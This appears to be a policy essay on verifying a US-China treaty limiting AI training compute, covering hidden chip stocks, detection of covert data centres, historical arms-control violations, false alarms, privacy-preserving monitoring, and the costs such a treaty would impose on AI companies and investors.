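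Even a seller with its own invoices can struggle to account for its chips. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented Nvidia hardware to Chinese customers, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 and could not find about 50,000 of them. Nvidia later said that it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it had "counted every one". Yet two of the eight data-centre operators on Nvidia's list of visits said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling. An American inspector in China, or a Chinese inspector in the United States, would probably get less help than Nvidia got from its own customer.

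### Why the opening count matters

To estimate the number of hidden chips, monitors would take the stock on the day the agreement began, add what factories and importers had supplied since, and subtract the chips that owners had declared or scrapped. New production would be relatively easy to count, but an error in the opening stock would be much harder to correct. If monitors missed 500,000 chips on the first day, every later estimate would be off by that amount until someone found the chips or they wore out.

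Epoch's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories at the end of 2025. Smuggled chips could bring the total to between 1.5 million and 2.8 million. If Beijing declared 1.5 million, Washington could not tell from these estimates whether the declaration was complete or 1.3 million short.

In principle, 1.3 million H100s running at 40% of their peak rate could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in just over two days, and 13,000 of them could do it in a little over seven months. The uncertainty is therefore much larger than the hardware a cheater would need.

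Beijing may not know the true number either. Private buyers acquired the smuggled chips, often through several middlemen, and have reasons to keep quiet about them. An honest Chinese declaration could be wrong by hundreds of thousands of chips, and if Washington later discovered the error, it might conclude that Beijing had cheated. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a related "missing chips problem", in which a government hides chips and claims to have lost them. Either government could make that claim, and some chips do get lost.

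Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad further complicate the count, because a declaration that covered only Chinese territory would leave them out. These companies rent American hardware in Southeast Asia, often legally, and Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely used chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute.

The opening error matters less as countries install new hardware. If compute doubled every six months, as in Gan's example, a hidden stock equal to a third of the declared one would equal about 2% of it after two years. This helps if the worry is which country leads, but much less if the agreement bans all runs above a fixed size, because the old hidden chips could still complete one.

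### How large a site could stay hidden

Hidden chips need a building, power and cooling, and a big enough site is hard to disguise. Koopmanschap and Barten put the threshold for satellite detection at ten megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, assuming nobody has deliberately hidden the site. Below that size, data centres start to look like ordinary commercial buildings, and there are many more of them. They cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above ten megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

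The 10,000 figure is based on one analysis of satellite images. Its software found every data centre above ten megawatts in the sample but missed all four smaller ones. Four is a very small number of cases, and Koopmanschap and Barten say that more effort, or an intelligence agency's methods, might reveal smaller sites.

Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. The size of a hidden site matters a great deal for a high cap, because a run of 10^26 operations would take 10,000 H100s most of a year but 100,000 H100s about a month.

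Better algorithms would make smaller sites more useful. If they halved the necessary computation three times, the site of 10,000 could do in about five weeks what now takes it most of a year. A detection threshold that is adequate when the parties sign may therefore not be adequate a few years later, even if the satellites improve.

Koopmanschap and Barten discuss detecting cheating but don't specify how the other side would then respond, or whether its response would deter anyone. Earlier treaties offer some evidence on that.

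### Two violations and what followed

The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and stockpiling of germ weapons, took effect in March 1975. The Soviet Union had helped to draft it but was already building a large secret programme in breach of it. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. When the US government publicly questioned Soviet compliance in March 1980, five years after the treaty took effect, Soviet officials blamed the outbreak on contaminated meat.

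Very little happened to the Soviet Union as a result. The convention, which is still in force, had no inspectors, and a complaint would have gone to the UN Security Council, where Moscow had a veto. The programme continued through the 1980s and employed tens of thousands of people. A senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989 and described the programme to British intelligence. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992, seventeen years after the convention took effect.

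The second case ended the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. American officials believe that Russia began flight tests of a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, around 2008. The United States raised the matter privately in 2013 and publicly accused Russia in July 2014, about six years after the tests began. Russia denied the charge and went on to deploy the missile. It kept the missile even after the United States imposed sanctions on two Russian companies in 2017 and left the treaty in August 2019.

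Russia appears to have used the treaty's permissions to develop the weapon. In 2018 Dan Coats, then the US Director of National Intelligence, said that Russia had tested the missile over long distances from a fixed launcher and over short distances from a mobile one. The treaty allowed some long-range tests from fixed launchers, for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. By combining the two sets of tests, Russia developed a mobile missile with a forbidden range. An AI developer could do something similar by combining permitted training runs and research projects.

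Delays of five and six years are about twice the 31-month average that is enough to deter cheating in Gan's example. Two cases are too few to estimate a detection rate, and nobody knows how many violations have escaped notice. Both also took place without inspectors on the ground, since inspections under the INF Treaty had ended in 2001. They are better evidence about what national technical means and defectors can detect alone than about a system with devices in every large data centre.

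The weak consequences are a more troubling precedent, because better equipment would not strengthen them. In both cases the accuser waited years for a remedy, and the violator kept much of what it had gained. Gan's model, by contrast, assumes that the victim restarts its own programme after a finding. Washington did free itself to build the kind of missile Russia was building, but only five years after publicly accusing Russia.

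In *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, Egel and Vaynman (2021) draw a more hopeful lesson from the same history. The Soviet Union broke the SALT II limits on long-range nuclear weapons and built a radar that violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Neither breach ended the agreement it violated, and the two governments still negotiated the INF Treaty. Egel and Vaynman also argue that a violated treaty may be worth keeping for the information it provides. They cite Open Skies, an agreement on observation flights, which helped Washington respond to Russia's actions in Ukraine in 2014 despite long-standing doubts about Russian compliance.

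This patience made sense when a breach added one radar or a modest number of missiles to large existing forces. It would make less sense in AI if a year of unanswered cheating could decide which country leads. Aarne and Petrie point out that discovering one secret data centre would also make the other side wonder how many more there were. They suggest that the cheater could accept more intrusive inspections for a time to rebuild trust, but this assumes that both governments still want the agreement.

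### When nobody can tell a fault from a violation

Many alarms from compute monitoring would be weaker evidence of cheating than a secret building. For example, a digital fingerprint might not match the data the owner later produces. Cankaya notes that the cause might be cheating, a cosmic ray that flipped one bit in a computer's memory, or checking software that misjudged an unusual case. A cheater can therefore blame a technical fault, which weakens deterrence. But if the verifier treats every fault as a violation, false accusations will soon destroy the agreement.

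The number of checks makes false alarms a practical problem. Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of workloads a day, even if it samples only a small share. At one million checks a day, a fault rate of one in a million would produce about one false alarm a day, and a rate of one in a billion would produce one about every three years.

When cheating is unlikely, most alarms can be false even if false alarms are rare. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 1% chance that Beijing is cheating in a given year. Suppose also that monitoring would expose cheating within the year 90% of the time, and that a serious false alarm occurs in 5% of honest years. If an alarm occurs, the chance that Beijing is cheating is only about 15%. If false alarms occurred in just 0.1% of honest years, that chance would be about 90%. Reducing false alarms can therefore help the agreement more than catching a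 few more cheats.

Cankaya's remedy is to test the equipment beforehand, so that both sides know the typical false alarms and their causes. They would also agree on a series of steps, each involving more disclosure and investigation, that ends in a finding of error or malice. Joint tests could also give them an agreed error rate. If the tests produced 30 mismatches a month from ordinary faults, a month with 50 would need an explanation, because chance alone would produce that many less than once in a thousand months.

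Even with an agreed rate of mismatches, a cheater could add three or four a month and stay within the normal variation. A government that planned to cheat would also have a reason to make its equipment look unreliable during the tests, so that the agreed rate would be set higher. Using both countries' equipment and repeating failed checks should make this harder, though repeating a check would not remove a fault in the original record.

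Cankaya has not settled the details of the procedure and asks specialists in nuclear, chemical and biological verification for help. The hardest part may be that an innocent country might have to reveal secrets to clear itself. Investigation also uses up the time available to respond. In Gan's example, a two-month delay in restarting made the last date on which the agreement could work eight months earlier.

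### Detecting a breach or preventing it

Hardware that blocked forbidden work would avoid some of these disputes. Aarne and Petrie study a security processor fixed to an AI chip inside a tamper-resistant case. It could either report what the chip had done, leaving governments to respond, or block any work that broke the agreed rules.

An agreement that relies on reports can collapse suddenly because both countries keep large numbers of unrestricted chips. If one country is caught cheating, both can immediately use all of those chips for the banned work. The race that follows could be faster and more dangerous than the one the agreement stopped. Enforcement built into the chips would slow such a collapse, because each country would first have to get past the restrictions on its own hardware.

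Aarne and Petrie nevertheless think that an agreement based on detection would probably be more stable. They ask how much a country gains by defecting first. Set the value of the agreement to each country at 1, the value of winning a race at W, and the chance that a race ends in catastrophe at p. If the first to defect wins with probability q, and losing is worth nothing, each country complies as long as

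W × (1 − p) × q < 1.

If W is 1.5 and p is 10%, the agreement holds as long as q is below 74%. Quick detection keeps q near 50%, because the victim can use its own chips as soon as it learns of the breach. But if the cheater has secretly broken the locks on its own chips, the victim's chips are still locked when it finds out, and q could be much higher.

The result depends heavily on W, the value of winning. If winning is worth twice as much as the agreement, q has to stay below 56%, unless the risk of catastrophe is also much higher. Aarne and Petrie chose their values as plausible examples. They also treat defeat by a rival as no better than catastrophe, and acknowledge that a more realistic value for defeat could make cheating more tempting.

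They describe one situation that favours prevention, in which a country could gain a decisive advantage within hours of breaking the rules, too quickly for any response to stop it. They did not consider this particularly plausible in 2025.

Governments may reject preventive hardware regardless of its effect on stability. A country that installed it could not resume frontier work in an emergency without other countries' consent. Its rival might also find a flaw, remove the restrictions on its own chips, and then block any change to the rules that still bound everyone else. Aarne and Petrie concede that the mere possibility of this could make such an agreement unacceptable to many key states. They mention a narrower use, in which chips need a licence to operate and a government can prove that its missing chips are no longer licensed. Other countries could then more safely believe a government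 that reported losing chips, but the same mechanism could also disable chips still in use.

Prevention would still need inspectors and intelligence agencies. Aarne and Petrie propose that monitors closely examine about one finished device in a thousand, which would have a 63% chance of exposing a batch of 1,000 sabotaged devices. By the same formula, the chance of exposing a batch of 100 would be less than 10%. The chips that both countries already own, including those smuggled into China, would also lack the locks.

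## Why can monitoring make a country less safe?

Letting inspectors enter any building at any time would settle many doubts about cheating, but governments rarely allow it. Inspectors looking for forbidden work also see permitted work and learn where a country is weak, so even a state that intends to comply can have good reason to keep them out.

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states refuse to open their territory to monitoring because openness would help a rival in a later war or arms race. Without that openness, each side fears that the other will cheat in secret. Rivals therefore seldom make arms control deals, even though a deal could give each side what it would have won through an arms race and save the expense of arming.

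### How much access is enough, and how much is too much

In the model, one state might arm and another watches it. The two bargain over a dispute in repeated rounds. In each round, the watching state either makes an offer or takes a costly action, such as an invasion, sanctions or an arms build-up. The other state decides whether to admit monitors and whether to accept the offer. If it accepts, it then chooses whether to try to arm, which costs money and may fail.

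At the start of the next round, a signal may reveal that a state tried to arm. Detection is more likely if monitors are present, and there are no false positives. If an attempt succeeds, everyone learns of the new weapons. A conflict ends the game, and the monitors' presence can improve its outcome for the monitoring state and worsen it for the monitored state.

A deal without cooperative monitoring relies on national technical means alone. It can work if

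δ[λ + (1 − λ)τ] × D ≥ δλ(N − V) − k.

Here τ is the chance of detecting an attempt to arm, λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds, and k is its cost. Each state values the next round at δ times the current one. D is what the deal saves by avoiding arming or conflict. N is the arming state's expected payoff once it has the new weapons, and V is its expected payoff with no deal. The left side is what the cheater could lose, weighted by the chance of detection, and the right side is the net gain from cheating.

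For illustration, suppose the dispute is worth 10 over all rounds. The arming state could expect 3 without a deal and 6 with new weapons, and the watching state could expect 5 from a conflict. Each attempt to arm lowers the arming state's payoff by 0.1 and succeeds one time in ten, and the discount factor δ is 0.9. The deal then saves about 0.53, and it works if the watching state can detect at least 29% of attempts in the round after they happen. If satellites and spies can detect that many, the deal doesn't need inspectors.

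If they cannot, inspectors have to raise τ. The same inequality must then hold at the higher τ, adjusted because the watching state may now punish cheating by attacking while the other side is exposed. A second condition also applies:

X + λN + (1 − λ)V − k/δ ≤ 1/(1 − δ).

X is what the watching state could expect to get from a conflict it started while its rival was open to monitoring. The right side is the total value of the dispute, which has to cover what the watching state could gain by exploiting its access plus what the other state could get by expelling the monitors and trying to arm. In the example, X can be at most 6.8, so access can add at most 1.8 to what the watching state expects from a conflict. If every level of access that deters cheating adds more than that, no deal is possible.

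The minimum access a deal needs therefore depends on how tempting cheating is, and the maximum a country can accept depends on how much damage the exposure does. If access revealed only compliance, there would be no maximum. Coe and Vaynman show that a deal would then always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, assuming that enough access makes detection nearly certain and that monitoring costs very little money. The assumption about cost looks reasonable for AI, but the one about detection is optimistic, since even welcome inspectors might need a long time to find 13,000 hidden chips in a country that has millions.

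The state doing the monitoring cannot credibly promise to ignore what it learns. In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that without a deal, a state stays closed even when everyone knows it is arming, because openness would still weaken it in a fight. They also extend the model to two states that both arm and both monitor. If the trade-off between transparency and security is severe for either state, that is enough to prevent a deal, so Washington and Beijing would each need to find the exposure tolerable.

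### Iraq's palaces and Britain's empty cupboard

After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors had to find out whether Iraq had given up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Outside surveillance was clearly inadequate, since Iraq had hidden the extent of its nuclear programme before the war and concealed most of its biological programme for years afterwards, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. By 1996 Iraq had suspended these programmes, but it kept obstructing the inspectors.

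Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, attribute Iraq's obstruction of weapons inspectors to Saddam Hussein's fear of being overthrown. The United States was helping his opponents, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Inspectors had to search the presidential palaces because they were large enough to hide weapons work, but Saddam also lived there. They had to question the staff of the Special Security Office because it had concealed the weapons programmes, but the same staff were his bodyguards. Almost every obstructed visit involved sites like these. On captured tapes, Saddam and senior officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Officials in Washington took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in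 2003.

The pattern of blocked visits is good evidence that Saddam's safety mattered, but it does not rule out other motives. Iraq planned to restart its weapons programmes once sanctions ended, and permanent inspections would have prevented that. Coe and Vaynman therefore probably go too far when they claim that Iraq had no other reason to refuse inspections.

Between the two world wars, the great powers limited their largest warships in the Washington and London naval treaties but failed to limit armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build in an open dockyard, and the British Admiralty thought inspection "clearly unnecessary". Armies and air forces were harder to watch, because a country could quickly expand its army with conscripts and switch an aircraft factory from airliners to bombers.

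Inspectors could have checked limits on these forces too. The Allies had supervised Germany's disarmament after the First World War, and Britain and France believed that the supervision worked. But Britain would not accept such supervision itself. Its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and it had promised in the Treaty of Locarno to help protect France from German attack. Ministers feared that inspectors would reveal the "bareness of the cupboard", as the First Lord of the Admiralty put it, and that France would stop believing the promise. The United States worried about what Japanese inspectors might learn about the defences of the Philippines.

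A large data centre is like a battleship in being big, slow to build and visible from above, but like an aircraft factory in that the machines inside can do civilian or military work. The theory therefore suggests that two rivals could limit the number of very large sites with little access to them, but that limiting what the chips compute would require inspectors or devices inside.

Limiting large data centres would be a blunt way to restrain AI training, because it would also restrict ordinary AI services and would miss the smaller sites that satellites cannot pick out. Coe and Vaynman note that the interwar powers could similarly have made army limits easier to check by banning the manufacture of all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. The damage to civilian life would probably have been too great.

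### What a data centre's records give away

Daley applies the theory to the clusters that train frontier models. The records that would prove compliance could also be used to draw other conclusions. The table lists the main ones, some taken from Daley and others inferred from what the records contain.

| Record | What it helps to check | What else a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips and how they connect | The largest run the site could complete | How much compute the country could mobilise, and how quickly |
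| Utilisation (how busy the chips are) | Whether unexplained chip-hours could hide a run | Spare capacity, and which sites stay busy when commercial demand falls |
| Network traffic | Whether many chips are training one model | How a laboratory divides the training work between machines |
| Outages | Whether a gap in the log has an innocent cause | How reliable the country's computing is, and which bottlenecks would stop it |

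If a country had a million covered chips and they were 60% busy on average, a rival that saw the monitoring data would know that the equivalent of 400,000 chips was available for an emergency. The rival might also learn from outage records how many of those chips would go down if one part of the power supply failed. A company would regard the traffic records mainly as trade secrets. Its government would also worry that the rival could copy the method they revealed and catch up.

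Records that look harmless one at a time can reveal more in combination. Daley warns that a series of summary reports may show the timing of a laboratory's experiments. An analyst who combined these reports with power use, satellite images, hiring, publications and chip deliveries might work out when the next model was due. The rival can also store the data and examine it again with better AI years later, so the inspected country has to guess what future systems could extract from it.

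Harack and colleagues also expect armed forces that depend on AI chips to refuse to let a rival know where all their chips are, because the locations would help someone plan a cyber attack, even in peacetime. They add that monitoring does no further harm if the rival's spies already have the information. Disclosing the address of a giant commercial site would therefore do little harm, but disclosing that an intelligence agency rents part of it might.

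Data centres are hard to inspect safely because their users share the same chips. Daley points out that one cluster may serve researchers, paying customers, intelligence analysts and military programmes. The owner would have to account for the chip-hours spent on secret work too. If an agency withheld even a tenth of one month's work at a site with 10,000 H100s, nobody could verify that the site had stayed under a cap of 10^24 operations.

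The trade-off may be more severe in one country than in the other. Coe and Vaynman expect it to be milder where the press is free, civilian firms own the sites, and those firms play no part in national security. The first two conditions fit American data centres much better than Chinese ones, but the third is becoming doubtful.

### When a laboratory holds a secret of state

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and withheld their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public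 and do not affect the newer post-quantum standards. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, called cooperation between such companies and the government essential to national security.

Less than five months earlier, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had publicly described two other attacks. Those attacks did not affect any system in use, which probably explains the difference.

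Neither company mentions arms control, but it is fair to infer that a private laboratory working on a commercial product can now hold state secrets. A foreign monitor with access to the unreleased model might be able to repeat the discovery. Even a log of when the laboratory ran unusual work could be useful to the monitor, since the companies consider the timing too sensitive to disclose. Officials would also have struggled to classify the work in advance, because the researchers learned what the models could do by testing them.

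This particular secret may not last. Monitoring can only reveal what the rival does not already know, and the joint statement warns that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. The weaknesses will also matter less as users move to the new standards, which both companies plan to do in the first half of 2027. But an AI treaty would have to last longer than this transition, and models able to find one such weakness may well find others.

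### How doubt leads to demands for more access

Daley's central argument is that these difficulties make one another worse. Suppose Beijing fears that traffic records would expose military work, so it offers only monthly totals. Washington then cannot rule out a hidden training run. American opponents of the agreement cite this doubt and demand a higher standard of proof, so Washington asks for the traffic records. Beijing takes the request as confirmation that the inspectors are there to spy, and restricts access further. This can happen even if everyone acts in good faith, and the two governments could just as easily swap roles.

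Governments have to decide how much proof of compliance is enough, because no technical measurement can settle it. Daley takes this point from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, and recalls that in 1963 Moscow offered three inspections a year for a nuclear test ban while Washington wanted seven, although seismology required neither number. Under a compute treaty, governments would also have to choose how large a secret training run they must be able to detect, with what probability, and how soon. Opponents can present any possible way of cheating as proof that the agreement is unverifiable. Some of these objections will be sound, which makes the others harder to dismiss.

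Better AI speeds up the cycle because software that finds more violations can also extract more secrets from the same records. In Coe and Vaynman's framework, domestic critics raise the minimum access needed for an agreement, while better analysis lowers the maximum a country can safely grant. Daley concludes that a stronger monitor can leave less room for an agreement.

Stronger analysis could also have the opposite effect by letting the watching state reach the same confidence with less data. Daley does not measure which effect is larger, so the loop is only a plausible danger. Governments have sometimes broken the loop, as Washington did in the INF talks when it dropped its own demand for inspections anywhere at any time.

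### Proving a claim without showing the data

Cryptography offers a possible way to weaken the trade-off. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) defines a zero-knowledge proof as one that shows a checker that a claim is correct, while revealing nothing about the hidden data beyond what the claim itself reveals. A laboratory could in principle prove that a run used fewer than 10^26 operations without showing its code, training data or model. Such proofs are not yet practical for this purpose, so for now Cankaya would rely on cable taps, repeated computation in a sealed system, and physical monitoring.

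Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, sees an advantage in using software to check compliance instead of human inspectors, who remember what they see. Both sides can read all of the software's code and confirm that it keeps and sends only the agreed result. Harack describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected shared code and ran it on private data from more than one organisation. The demonstration used confidential computing features that some AI chips already have. Harack thinks these features are probably good enough for commercial models but would not trust them with state secrets, because their designers did not build them to withstand attacks by the United States or China.

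Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose tapping every data cable between a cluster and the outside world to fingerprint the traffic. A later check of the fingerprints would miss messages that a cheater could hide in the timing of the signals or in the headers that direct them, so the design adds a gateway that removes those hidden channels. The aim is to stop the results of undeclared work from leaving through the cables. A demonstration device might take a small team a few months to build, though it would still have to withstand attacks from two intelligence services.

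Even perfect cryptography cannot hide the information in the report itself. A rival learns almost nothing if a site reports "no violation" every week, as everyone expects, but it learns how heavily the site is used if the report gives the number of chip-hours. Negotiators should therefore prefer yes-or-no answers to quantities.

A proof about declared work also does not cover work that the owner leaves out. Baker and colleagues treat finding undeclared work as a separate task, and suggest power meters and similar sensors as one way to do it at known sites. A meter shows roughly how much computation the machines did, but not what they computed. The alternative is to read counters on the chips, but *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) points out that the operator controls those chips and that the tamper-resistant readings this method needs do not yet exist. The paper calculates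 an upper limit on the hidden work that a given power record allows, though it is still unclear how tight such limits can be against a determined cheater. Power readings also reveal how heavily the machines are used. Undeclared sites have no meter to read, so intelligence agencies have to search for them.

### A data centre that neither side can read

The sealed tests have to run somewhere both governments trust, which is the purpose of a jointly verified data centre. Harack points out that the centre would also protect the verifier's secrets. A country that knew the test questions could train its model to pass them, and a test for knowledge of biological weapons might itself contain dangerous knowledge.

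Such a centre would be what Coe and Vaynman call a third-party monitor, which sees everything and reports only whether a state complied. In principle this removes the trade-off, but a state may suspect the monitor of bias or fear that its rival has infiltrated it. The United States reportedly infiltrated the UN inspectors in Iraq. Software that both sides have read should ease the worry about bias. The worry about infiltration could be worse than it was in Iraq, because the centre would handle both countries' most valuable models.

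Sending only small samples would give limited protection, because the centre needs the model's weights from the start of a stretch of training to repeat it, and even those partly trained weights may be nearly as valuable as the finished model. Both governments would also have to accept the centre's chips, although each distrusts hardware that the other designed. They would also have to agree on where to put the centre, since a host government could seize it if the treaty collapsed.

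### Leaving military sites out

Negotiators could instead exempt the most sensitive places. Iran's 2015 nuclear deal opened its reactors and centrifuge plants to thorough monitoring, but not the military bases where it had reportedly tested high explosives. Coe and Vaynman defend this choice because access to the bases could have given the United States targets for a later attack. They argue that this risk might have made a deal with perfect transparency impossible, and that the monitoring Iran did accept may have been enough.

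Whether the same approach suits AI depends on how much computing an exempt site could do. At 40% of peak speed, 1,000 H100s would need almost eight years for a run of 10^26 operations, so two governments that capped runs at that level could ignore a site of that size. The same chips could complete a run of 10^24 operations in about a month. An exempt site with 100,000 chips could exceed either cap within about a month. Small exemptions are therefore compatible with a high cap but not with a pause, and armed forces that come to rely on AI will want large ones.

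The other side would also need evidence that an exempt site was as small as its owner claimed, and providing that evidence would reveal something about military computing. Harack and colleagues suggest research on data centres in containers. Inspectors would check a container, fit it with monitoring equipment and let the owner move it to a secret location. The equipment would keep reporting without revealing its location. It is unknown whether anyone can build a reporting device that a rival's signals intelligence cannot trace.

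They also advise governments to start keeping AI facilities away from other sensitive equipment now, before any treaty. This is cheap for new buildings and requires no trust in the rival. It is harder for agencies that share commercial clusters, because they would have to pay for their own machines and could no longer borrow extra ones in a crisis. It also would not have protected the cryptographic discoveries, which came from companies testing their own models.

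### Separating the signal from the secret

Daley proposes judging all these schemes by a standard called filterability. Both the technology and the rules of the institution that runs it should help separate evidence of compliance from everything else the monitoring could reveal. The inspected country must also be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. A promise by inspectors to ignore what they see would not meet this standard.

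Daley wants a technical body to state which adversary a scheme must withstand and then measure how much information the scheme leaks, including what a rival could learn by asking repeatedly and combining the answers with other data. One trial might give two teams of analysts the same public information about a laboratory, and give one team the compliance reports as well. If the team with the reports predicted the laboratory's next training run more accurately, the difference would measure the leak, and negotiators could discuss that measurement instead of a suspicion.

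The evidence so far is thin. Daley cites research that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but none of these was a whole monitoring system under attack by a state. A filter also controls only the channels the agreement creates, so each country's intelligence agencies could still combine a compliance report with intercepted messages or a defector's account. No joint body could audit those agencies.

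Joint experiments could begin without a treaty, and they would show both governments how much each monitoring method reveals before either had committed to a negotiating position. Daley cites the precedent of the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades testing methods later used to verify the ban on nuclear tests. AI monitoring would need much shorter testing cycles, because next year's models could infer things from the same records that a leakage test today would miss.

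## What would AI companies and investors lose?

The two governments would sign a compute treaty, but private companies own most of the machines it would cover. Epoch AI traced about 78% of the world's frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. A treaty binds states, so each government would have to pass laws or issue orders requiring its companies to count chips, keep records and admit inspectors. The companies would bear many of the losses without having agreed to the terms.

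### Can the governments make their companies comply?

The US government can act quickly against an AI company. Fortune (2026) reported that in mid-2026 Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The Fable suspension lasted nineteen days, according to speechmap's *Algorithmic Prior Restraint*. It ended after a government agency approved the settings of the model's cybersecurity filters. Officials needed no new statute for this, and speechmap expects they could do it again.

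Forcing a company to admit foreign inspectors for years would be harder. The US Constitution limits searches of business premises, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so the government may owe compensation if it takes them. An American company can also sue, lobby Congress and pay for election campaigns.

Chinese companies have fewer ways to resist. In November 2020 regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, a payments company, two days before trading was due to start. State-owned telecoms companies also run many of China's data centres. So Beijing could probably open the sites it knows about to monitoring sooner than Washington could, although smuggled chips would still be hard to find.

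Beijing's control over its companies makes it easier to impose a treaty on them but harder for Washington to believe their declarations. A government that can order a company to admit inspectors can also order it to hide a building from them. An American company would find it harder to keep such an order secret, because its staff can talk to journalists and its lawyers can go to court.

### Which losses come with which agreement

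Companies could lose trade secrets, working time and future revenue. One building may hold several companies' secrets, including the developer's training methods, the cloud company's network design and spare capacity, and the customers' data. A trade secret has legal protection only while it stays secret, and international inspectors usually have immunity from lawsuits, so a company might get no compensation after a leak. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of what the company cannot publish because it is commercially sensitive. Compute monitoring would require some of this information.

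The cost of lost working time is easier to estimate. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing described in Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026). That is about $185 million a day. If installing monitoring devices interrupted 5% of its sales for a week, Anthropic would lose about $65 million. It could afford that once, but frequent interruptions could drive customers to a competitor whose machines had not been opened to install the devices.

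Forgone revenue is what a company would have earned from models that the agreement stops it from building. It is separate from current revenue, because even the strict halt Scher and colleagues propose would keep existing AI applications available.

| | Declarations | Cap on training runs | Pause in frontier development |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trade secrets** | Size and timing of large runs, and the chip and network records used to check them | Records of all work on covered chips, including customers' work | The same records, plus inspectors on site and interviews with researchers |
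| **Working time** | Fitting devices and occasional visits | Continuous sampling, repeated computation and investigations of mismatches | The same, plus moving chips to monitored sites |
| **Future revenue** | None in principle | Products that need larger training runs | Products that need any new frontier model |

A developer with valuable trade secrets and modest growth plans might fear inspections more than a cap. Most of the large American companies have enormous growth plans and have already promised to pay for them.

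### Why fixed commitments make a cap expensive

The filing also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would need about thirteen years to bring in that much revenue, and it was making an operating loss. Its revenue had risen twelvefold over the previous year, and the commitments make sense only if it keeps growing quickly.

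Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which build the data centres, have committed even more. Their promised future spending exceeded $3 trillion by late October 2026, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026). The total includes energy, leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. Adding Anthropic's $895 billion would count some computing twice, because Anthropic rents from several of these companies.

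Suppose a company pays 100 a year for computing and earns 120, for a profit of 20. If a duty to declare training runs causes small delays that cut revenue by 1%, profit falls to 18.8. Suppose instead that a cap cuts revenue by a quarter, to 90. If the company can also cut its computing by a quarter, it pays 75 and still makes 15. If contracts oblige it to keep paying 100, it loses 10. The cap therefore lowers profit by 5 if the company's spending is flexible and by 30 if it is fixed.

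The company would lose less if it could move its training chips to serving customers. That depends on whether customers want more of the existing models at a price that covers the contracts. Switching also takes time, since a site that suits training may be far from users or have the wrong network for serving them.

A cap would probably hurt shareholders before it affected the companies' accounts. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was preparing to go public while describing a potential market of $30 trillion. Anyone who buys shares on that basis is paying largely for products that do not exist yet, and a cap would make some of them illegal to train.

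Lenders could lose money too. Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026) that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one part more likely to spread. Cloud companies rely on income from developers' contracts to rent computing to repay their debts. If a cap led a large developer to break its contracts, the losses could reach banks and pension funds.

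The Bank was warning about AI profits falling short, whatever the cause, and did not discuss a treaty. But its warning suggests that finance ministries would have their own reasons to oppose a sudden cap. Declarations would carry much less of this risk, because companies could still build and sell the models that are supposed to pay for the data centres.

### Labs that already accuse each other

American companies would open their buildings to inspectors from a country that Washington accuses of copying their models. Distillation lets a developer copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights. The developer asks the model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. An ordinary customer account is enough to start.

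The United States has accused China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American systems, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). China replied that Washington was trying to suppress Chinese companies and build a "monopoly of the AI industry." That reply is about American motives, so it leaves open how much copying took place. Outsiders cannot easily tell, since two models can also give similar answers when their developers used similar public data.

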